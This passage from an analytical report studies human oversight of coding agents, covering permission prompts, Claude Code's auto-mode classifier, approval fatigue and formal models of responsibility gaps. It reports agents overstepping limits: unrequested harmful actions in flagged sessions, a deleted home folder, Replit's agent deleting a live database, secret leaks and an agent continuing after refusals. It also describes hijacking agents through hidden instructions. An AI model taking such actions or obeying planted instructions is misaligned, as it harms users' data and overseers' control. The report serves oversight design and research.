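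Auto mode addresses the second objection by giving the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions. The classifier also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. The first objection is harder to answer. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything the user didn't clearly authorise as forbidden, but the 17% figure suggests this works only partly.

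It is also unclear what a refusal rules out. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant said he had refused several requests from Codex. It stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. A person who refuses a command may mean "not this way" or "not at all", and the prompt doesn't distinguish between them.

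### What users do with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

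Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they switch from approving each step to monitoring the agent. This is plausible, but its researchers mention two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default at the time pushed beginners towards approving everything. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it probably left. Following the same users over time would help settle this.

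Experienced users' higher interruption rate is also only weak evidence that they catch mistakes. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The figures don't show how many other turns needed a correction.

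An abort right is also less useful when nobody is watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long. The agent can partly make up for this by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation. These pauses give the user a chance to object, but only when the model detects that it should ask.

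Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company reported earlier. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. About 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

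### The case for changing the default

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands. The table follows from the totals Anthropic gives:

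| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

The experiment probably exaggerates this large difference. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Clearly dangerous commands are also an easy test for a classifier whose known weakness is misjudging what the user agreed to. The company's own figure for real cases is 17% missed, compared with 11% here. The results don't include how many safe commands the testers or auto mode would have refused, although the 0.4% from the earlier tests suggests that auto mode would refuse few.

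Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Comparing the modes' overall rates of harm requires knowing how often each mode's sessions are flagged. For example, if 100 of 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of 100,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, those rates would give about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions. Users also choose their mode, and a manual session can include commands that ran unreviewed under an old standing permission.

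A third comparison is less relevant to human oversight. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through instructions hidden in material it read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, a similar feature. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so most of the difference comes from the models. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

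The evidence supports auto mode for people who would otherwise approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and earlier wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

The new default also affects who is responsible for a mistake. A user who switched on auto mode chose to give up her right to approve actions, but Anthropic made that choice for a new customer who has never opened the settings, although she received a notice. If the classifier lets a destructive command through, the new customer is harder to blame than a user who approved the command.

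### Rules that users write themselves

If people are bad at approving actions one at a time, it might help to have them decide in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day of everyday tasks, such as email and an airport trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

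Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the others to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

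| | Approve every action | AI model filters | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved when the prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules were the worst at stopping overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the action came up. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this design, and the other 15 ran automatically because of "allow" rules.

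Yan can't say why these participants approved more. People who would have refused may have already chosen "never", leaving a more permissive group to answer the prompts, but that can't explain the whole difference. The lounge pass came up as a prompt for 31 of the 35 people with rules, and 19 of them approved it. Even counting the other four as refusals, 54% of the group approved the pass, compared with 32% of those who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that anything that still reached them was probably fine.

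The second design also shows that a good filter isn't enough, because the AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved nearly half of them. Auto mode in Claude Code avoids some of these approvals by sending a blocked action back to the agent before asking the user.

An overreaching action isn't necessarily harmful. Under the third design, every participant who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and they may have liked the idea. The study used a scripted day with no real money at stake, and Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment, although the original sample gave similar results. Programmers may behave differently. Still, the study is strong evidence that the option to set rules doesn't make people decide much in advance.

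### Fatigue or harmless requests

The 97% approval rate could mean that users have approval fatigue and stop reading prompts because there are so many, or that nearly all the actions are harmless. People often assume fatigue, but the rate can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose two programmers each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. Dora refuses all ten, plus 20 others she considers unnecessary. Emil refuses 30 at random without reading them, so on average he stops 0.3 dangerous commands. Both approve 97% of the prompts, and they would also have the same causal responsibility share if one recorded only proposals and answers.

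The testers approved most of the dangerous commands. They caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that looks like fatigue. A low refusal rate alone isn't evidence of careless approval, because most requests appear to be harmless. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions at Anthropic, so someone who refused 3% of prompts could easily be refusing everything dangerous.

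However, fatigue can't explain why the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Some may not have cared, since it was only a test. Others may not have understood what they were reading, like the pilots who consented without noticing a conflict. Zhong and colleagues cite a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of overreaching actions when they had to approve each action. They had only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient where relevant. The studies differ too much to show how much the wording mattered, but its effect would be easy to test.

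Salerno and colleagues asked programmers and other practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
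| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

These answers suggest that many people save their attention for requests that look risky. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, but it fails when a dangerous request looks ordinary. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so careful reading is probably less common than they reported.

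Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people also approve when they are tired or in a hurry. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said he wouldn't read anything. A program that learned from his approvals under that deadline would give the agent much more freedom than he might want on an ordinary day.

A vendor could test these explanations by inserting fake dangerous requests, which would never run, at random points in the real work of users who had agreed to the test. If users refused nearly all the fakes, the high approval rate would mostly reflect harmless requests. If they refused them early in a session but approved them later, fatigue would be the better explanation. If they approved them from the start, either the prompts would be at fault or users would never have been reading them. Response times would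 help tell these two apart, since nobody can understand a ten-line script in half a second. The vendor could also show users the next day what their approved commands had changed and ask which ones they regretted.

### Why reversibility matters

Whether interrupting an agent is enough depends on whether the user can undo what it has already done. In the earlier example of a program that deletes ten records a second, an operator who needs two seconds to react is too late to stop the first 20 deletions. If the computer has a copy of those records, she can restore them after pressing Stop, so she loses nothing even though she stopped the program late.

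| What the agent has done | Can the user undo it? | What an interruption still saves |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a file that version control has saved | Yes, easily | Everything |
| Deleted work that nobody had saved elsewhere | No | Only the files not yet deleted |
| Sent an email to a customer | No | Only the emails not yet sent |
| Sent a password to a stranger | No, but she can change the password | Nothing, if the stranger has already used it |

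Version control covers only files and changes saved in it, so auto mode's assumption that users can undo edits in the project folder is reasonable but not always right. Anthropic has since made the classifier check for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it.

In Anthropic's February study, an AI model working from limited context classified only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 300 actions would take two or three irreversible ones on average. The rate also doesn't measure how serious those actions are.

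Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or had flaws that would allow it. Among the cases of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% were overwrites of files, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People seldom report mistakes they fixed in a minute, so the 40% can't be applied to all mistakes.

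The reports also show why prompts fail. In 80 of the 290, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. Some of the mistakes were tiny. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" also stands for that folder on many systems. Nobody could have interrupted that in time, and only a backup could restore the files.

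Undoing harm also requires noticing it. Where user awareness was known, the user noticed at once in most cases, found out later in 10% and never found out in 8%. The cases that users never noticed were mostly secret leaks demonstrated by security researchers. Leaks are a particular problem because people tend to think of reading as safe. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, although 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If an agent reads a password file and passes on its contents, nobody can undo the disclosure.

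Zhong and colleagues therefore suggest treating file changes and access to secrets differently. Their experimental system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without approval for each command. If a command tries to read a protected file, such as the key that gives access to the user's other computers, the system first prompts the user and names the file. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent found and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from users.

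This is a sensible use of an approval right because it asks for approval where an interruption would come too late. But the user still has to review the changes at the end, and someone who clicks through a hundred prompts may also accept a hundred changes without reading them. The system also covers only files, so it can't take back an email or restore a database on another computer.

The agent's access therefore matters as much as how closely the user watches it. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work because its sandbox settings allowed it to change live systems. Someone who bypasses the approval prompts on a project with good backups risks losing an hour's work. If the agent can also change a company's live database, the user may interrupt it too late, and the person who gave it that access had the best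 chance to prevent the loss.

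## Using formal analysis to redesign authority

In most of the cases so far, investigators worked out after a loss who could have prevented it. Designers can use the same game trees before anything goes wrong, to find outcomes for which nobody would be responsible and to compare ways of making someone responsible for them.

### When a procedure has no gap

Naumov and Tao give an exact test for responsibility gaps in yes-or-no procedures where everyone sees all the earlier moves. They call a person a dictator at a point in the procedure if that person could force either outcome from there. A procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when every path through it passes a point where somebody is a dictator, though it can be a different person on different paths. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship, although it need not involve a vote.

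One of their examples is a US Senate with only two senators, who vote on paper, and a Vice President who breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President can decide either way and is responsible for the result. If they agree, nobody could have forced the opposite result, so nobody is responsible. In another example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member can force a result alone, but the dean could have forced either one at the start, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides. This seems right for an administrator who delegates an unpopular decision.

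One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If somebody on the path could have forced either outcome, she could have forced the opposite of the one that occurred, so she is responsible. The other half, in simplified form, goes as follows:

1. Take a procedure without gaps and any path through it. Somebody is responsible at the end, so at some point on the path somebody could force an outcome. Find the first such point, and suppose that Alice could force Yes there.
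2. Suppose also that Alice could not force No. Then nobody else could either, because two people can't both guarantee opposite outcomes at the same moment. If each followed her plan, the procedure would have to end both ways.
3. Let Alice follow her plan for Yes. Since she couldn't force No, at least one of the points that may come next is also one where she can't force No. She can still force Yes there, so nobody else can force No.
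4. Repeat step 3 until the procedure ends. It ends in Yes, and from Alice's point onwards nobody could ever force No.
5. Somebody must be responsible for this Yes, because the procedure has no gaps. That person could force No at some point before Alice's. But Alice's point was the first at which anyone could force anything, so the supposition in step 2 was false, and Alice was a dictator.

The theorem fails when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a program can delete, archive or keep a file. The operator rules out one option, and the program picks one of the other two. The operator is responsible for whatever happens, because she could have ruled it out, but neither she nor the program can ever choose freely among all three options.

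A responsibility gap may also be worth keeping. Nobody is responsible when a missile crew fails to launch, and by the theorem the only way to close that gap is to let one person launch a missile alone, which the two-person rule exists to prevent.

### The action that nobody proposed

An approval right alone leaves a gap in responsibility when the machine proposes nothing. Suppose the clean-up program can either propose deleting a file or do nothing, and the operator can only approve or reject proposals. If the program proposes the deletion, she can force either outcome. If it proposes nothing, the file stays. She could not have forced the deletion, because she had no proposal to approve, and the program could not have forced it either, because she might have refused. If the file carried a virus, nobody is responsible for leaving it there, even if one counts the program as an agent.

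A right to initiate closes this gap. If the operator can delete a file without waiting for a proposal, every path contains a point where she can force either outcome. But this also makes her responsible for every infected file that the program overlooks, including files she has never heard of. This unreasonable result follows from the assumption that she knows everything.

When people lack information, Naumov and Tao can only place the gap-free procedures between two conditions:

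- If every path contains somebody who knows how to force either outcome, there is no gap.
- If there is no gap, every path contains somebody who knows how to force one outcome and could force the other, perhaps without knowing how.

The difference between the conditions matters for operators. Suppose Alice and Bob draw straws to decide an election between them, but Bob may withdraw instead of drawing. He knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win, but he doesn't know which. He meets the weaker condition, yet if he draws the losing straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

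The operator with the right to initiate is in a similar position if one of her 10,000 files is infected and she can't tell which. She could remove it by deleting everything, but if losing good files also counts as a failure, she has no strategy that she knows will work. The new button closes the gap only if she also gets information, such as the results of a virus scan that doesn't depend on the clean-up program.

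### Changing who decides last

Designers can sometimes close a responsibility gap without giving anyone new powers. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance team that judges will disqualify unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume, and they forget to coordinate.

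| Order of choosing | Who is responsible if the judges disqualify the team |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles, since either could have matched Ann |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann alone, since she could have matched either man |

Jiang and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a fault too, because each person may leave the problem to the other. By that standard the last order is best. But changing the order doesn't always work. A clemency petition that needs approval from both the board and the governor leaves a gap whichever of them decides first.

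### Responsibility for the gap itself

Some responsibility gaps will remain after any sensible redesign. In their work on higher-order responsibility, Jiang and Naumov ask who is responsible for such a gap. A person has second-order responsibility for a bad outcome if nobody is responsible for it in the ordinary sense and that person could have guaranteed that no such gap would arise.

Suppose that three factories on the river decide in the order A, B, C, and that each has enough pollutant to kill the fish alone. Responsibility then falls as follows:

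| What happens | Who is responsible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A and B hold back, C dumps | C, first order | C could have saved the fish |
| A holds back, B dumps | B, second order | B could have ensured that C would answer for any deaths |
| A dumps | A, third order | A could have ensured that B or C would answer, at first or second order |

A less formal example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a committee member, that member is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair fell ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order responsibility gap.

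The same idea applies to an unstaffed desk. Suppose a manager can't switch off the clean-up program but can decide whether anyone sits at the desk with the Cancel button. Staffing the desk doesn't guarantee that the file survives, because the operator may ignore the countdown, but it does guarantee that someone is responsible if the file is lost. So if the manager leaves the desk empty, he has second-order responsibility.

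Factory A has only third-order responsibility, although its waste was enough to kill the fish, so the order of responsibility doesn't rank blame. Shi's notion of seeing to an outcome describes A's part better, because A could guarantee the fish's deaths from the start and did so.

An alternative is to blame the smallest group whose members could have prevented the outcome together. If A holds back and then B and C both dump, that group is B and C, and each can blame the other. Under the second-order definition, only B is responsible.

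Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ agents each act once, in a fixed sequence, a designer never needs to consider more than $n$ orders of responsibility to find somebody responsible, as long as some combination of actions is acceptable. Sometimes fewer orders are enough. For example, if A can kill the fish alone but B and C can do so only together, two orders cover every case. Because the theorem holds for every procedure of this kind, finding somebody responsible at some order is not evidence that a procedure is well designed. The number of orders needed to cover every case is more informative.

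Finding that number is hard in general. To check whether one order is enough, a computer must determine whether, for every bad combination of actions, there is somebody who had an action that would have worked for every later choice by the others. That question has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and each further order adds two more. Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether $d$ orders suffice is as hard as any question with $2d+1$ such layers, so nobody expects a method that is always fast. This hardly matters for a handful of people, since ten people with a yes-or-no choice each can produce 1,024 combinations, which a computer can list, but thirty people can produce over a billion.

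### The duty to warn

Someone else may have known what the operator should do. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) starts from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, killed Tatiana Tarasoff less than two months after telling a psychiatrist at his university's clinic that he meant to do it. The psychiatrist had reported this to the campus police. Tarasoff's parents could have taken her away for a while, but they didn't know when the danger would be greatest.

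In the model, Poddar's depression is at its worst in either October or November. The parents can take a holiday in either month, but they don't know which one would save her. The university knows that the worst month is October, so it knows that a holiday then would save her.

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, one group has a duty to warn another about an outcome if the second group had a plan that would prevent it in every situation the first group couldn't distinguish from the actual one. If the outcome then occurs, the first group is to blame. They call this second-order blameworthiness, which is different from second-order responsibility for a gap. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include warning them.

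When an operator receives a deletion request, the person with this duty might be a backup administrator who knows that the file is the only copy. For the airline pilots who lost their altitude restrictions, it might be the designers, who knew that changing the runway deletes the restrictions and that re-entering them would solve the problem.

The definition is too broad in some ways. It doesn't require the first group to have had the means or time to pass on what it knew. It also pools a group's knowledge, so two clerks who each know half the answer count as a group that knows it, even if they have never met. Any larger group that includes them counts too. Naumov and Tao describe four ways to narrow the blame to a smallest group, and leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

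### Redesigning the Patriot order

The Patriot case is a good test because the tactical director's single order both readied the launchers and, in automatic mode, fired a missile.

The model below is this report's own, and its timings are invented. It assumes that the screen shows an incoming missile, which may really be a friendly aircraft, and that the director doesn't know which mode the batteries are in. It makes these further assumptions:

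- The launchers take 5 seconds to get ready.
- The director needs 12 seconds to check the track data, which always reveal what the target is.
- A launch within 15 seconds stops a real missile.
- An interceptor reaches its target 5 seconds after launch.
- Nobody can change the mode in the time available, and no battery crew intervenes.

```
Chance
 ├── s1  missile,  semi-automatic mode
 ├── s2  missile,  automatic mode
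 ├── s3  aircraft, semi-automatic mode
 └── s4  aircraft, automatic mode

Director, in each case (cannot tell s1, s2, s3 and s4 apart)
 ├── keeps the launchers on standby
 ├── checks the track, then orders "ready" if it is a missile
 └── orders "ready", then checks the track
```

Failure means that a missile gets through or that an interceptor destroys an aircraft. The last row of the table shows the redesign.

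| Plan | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on standby | Missile gets through | Missile gets through | Safe | Safe |
| Check, then "ready" | Too late, after 17 seconds | Too late, after 17 seconds | Safe | Safe |
| "Ready", then check | Missile stopped | Missile stopped | Safe | Aircraft lost |
| "Ready", check, then separate permission to fire | Missile stopped | Missile stopped | Safe | Safe |

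Under the old arrangement, every plan fails in at least one situation. The director has no known strategy for preventing failure, so he isn't counterfactually responsible for it, and neither is anybody else in the model.

A display of the current mode would not have solved this. If the director had known that the batteries were in automatic mode, he would have had only s2 and s4 to consider, but each of his three plans would still have failed in one of them. He would have known that his order would fire a missile, but he couldn't have readied the launchers and checked the target at the same time.

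In the redesign, "Ready" only prepares the launchers, and in both modes nothing fires until the director gives permission with a second control. The launchers are ready after 5 seconds, the check ends after 12, and he gives permission only if the target is a missile. This plan works in all four situations, so he has a known strategy and is responsible if he fails. He also knows he could cause a failure by doing the opposite of what the check suggests, so he meets Naumov and Tao's stricter condition and the gap closes. The Weapon Safe control that the Army introduced after the war works similarly.

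How much the separation helps depends on the time available. If the check takes $c$ seconds, the launchers take $r$ and a launch is useful for $T$, the director has a known strategy under the old arrangement when

$$c + r \le T,$$

and under the new one when

$$\max(c, r) \le T.$$

With these timings, the new control helps only if he has between 12 and 17 seconds. If he has more, he can do the check while the launchers are on standby, so the old arrangement is good enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have had less than 12 seconds, and a faster check would have helped them more than another switch.

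An officer at another battery who had examined the track and recognised an aircraft would have had a duty to warn the director, because he would have known that the director should stay on standby. A colleague who knew only that the system was in automatic mode would not have had this duty, because no plan avoids both kinds of failure in that mode. The definition of the duty to warn can therefore also be too narrow, since a director who heard that his order would fire a missile might well have thought again.

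### Probabilities

Real track data are sometimes misleading, so suppose the check is right only 95% of the time. The director then has no known strategy under either arrangement, and the two are equally bad by the strict definition. But if the batteries are in automatic mode and half of such tracks are aircraft, his best plan fails 50% of the time under the old arrangement and 5% of the time under the new one.

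*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, from 2026, offers a way to measure such differences. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If the first brakes, it still fails to stop 20% of the time, and the second fails 60% of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash. The method fixes what some of the cars actually did and assumes that the others do their best to avoid a crash:

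1. Neither car brakes, so the probability of a crash is 1.
2. The first car doesn't brake and the second tries to, so it is 0.6.
3. The second doesn't brake and the first tries to, so it is 0.2.
4. Both try to brake, so it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A car's share of responsibility, called its Shapley value, is the amount that its failure to brake adds to the risk, averaged over the two orders in which one can add the cars. The first car gets ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second gets ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that remains even if both cars brake. The first car's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping.

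The same subtraction works for a Patriot director who fires without checking. His share is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 under the new arrangement and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under the old one. The redesign therefore lets him remove a substantial risk by checking, though it gives him no guarantee.

### What the calculations cost

The amount of computation these methods need depends largely on how the designer writes down the procedure. A full tree is easy to analyse but grows quickly with the number of people. A formula can be much shorter, but analysing it may take far longer.

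| Source | What the method finds | Cost in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and colleagues | Whether a group is responsible when players lack information | Moderate growth with the size of the tree for a group, possibly much faster growth for one person's part in it | Coin games with two or three players |
| Jiang and Naumov | Whether a procedure written as a formula has gaps or shared responsibility | No method that is always fast, unless a widely held conjecture is false | Two or three people |
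| *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* | Each agent's share when chance plays a part | Moderate memory, but possibly very long running times | Two cars, three states |

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) provides algorithms for attributing and anticipating the responsibility of a single agent in a changing environment. Its example is a robot that decides in the morning and the afternoon whether to water a plant, when it may also rain. The designer describes the outcome and the environment in LTLf, a formal language for events over time. In the worst case, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the environment's description. A description with five parts could take $2^{2^5}$ steps, or about 4.3 billion, and a sixth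 part squares that number. Many real descriptions will be easier.

All these examples are small enough to solve by hand, but hand calculation can introduce mistakes. The 2026 probabilistic paper reports no software or experiments. When it later has the two cars weigh responsibility against travel time, its formula for the probability of a crash gives zero if neither car brakes, whereas the earlier example gives one, so the percentages that follow are unreliable. A simple program that lists every path would catch such mistakes. For one operator and one machine it would run almost instantly, so most of the time will go into drawing the right tree.

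### Objections to the method

One objection to these models is that they assume people know the tree. Baier and colleagues state that their players know the game, the other players and the possible outcomes, but the Patriot director apparently didn't know what his own order would do. A modeller can represent such ignorance as extra situations, as the Patriot model does with the two modes, but only for possibilities the modeller thinks of. After an accident, everyone knows which situations to include, but the engineers who designed a system so that changing the runway deleted altitude restrictions evidently didn't think of a pilot who would not expect this.

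The definitions also count any strategy, even a burdensome or improper one. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, but once he braked, the lorry driver could not have prevented it. Under the definitions, only the careful driver is therefore responsible. The procedure is excellent by Jiang and Naumov's criteria because it leaves no gap and no shared responsibility, but it holds the wrong person responsible.

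De Giacomo and colleagues propose a partial remedy called inexcusable responsibility. An agent is inexcusably responsible only if some alternative would have done at least as well whatever the environment did, and better in the actual case. Suppose a plant needs water exactly once. A robot waters it in the morning, and then it rains. Not watering would have been better that day but worse on a dry day, so the robot is not inexcusably responsible for the overwatering.

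This protects people who made a reasonable bet, but not the driver at the yellow light, because driving on avoids the collision in every case. To protect the driver, the modeller has to count running the light as a failure too, just as the file model had to count useless files that the operator refused to delete. The 2026 paper subtracts a penalty for responsibility from each agent's reward, which helps predict what agents will choose. But it still calculates responsibility without considering the drawbacks of the alternative.

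The most serious objection is that a redesign can move responsibility on paper without making the operator any more able to prevent harm. Giving an operator the right to initiate does this if the operator doesn't know which files are infected, and so does giving a separate permission control to a director who has ten seconds to act. A manufacturer could add either and claim to have closed a gap.

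The reply is to compare what the operator can knowingly prevent before and after the change, counting wrong refusals as failures. By that test, the Patriot redesign helps a director who has 15 seconds but not one who has ten. But the test assumes that the director carries out the check. The airline pilots in the simulator could also have refused the clearances, but they often missed what was wrong with them. An army could put directors in a simulator with the new control, show them a mixture of real and false tracks, and count how many aircraft they fire on. If they fire on no fewer than with the old control, the redesign has made them responsible for the losses without helping to prevent any.
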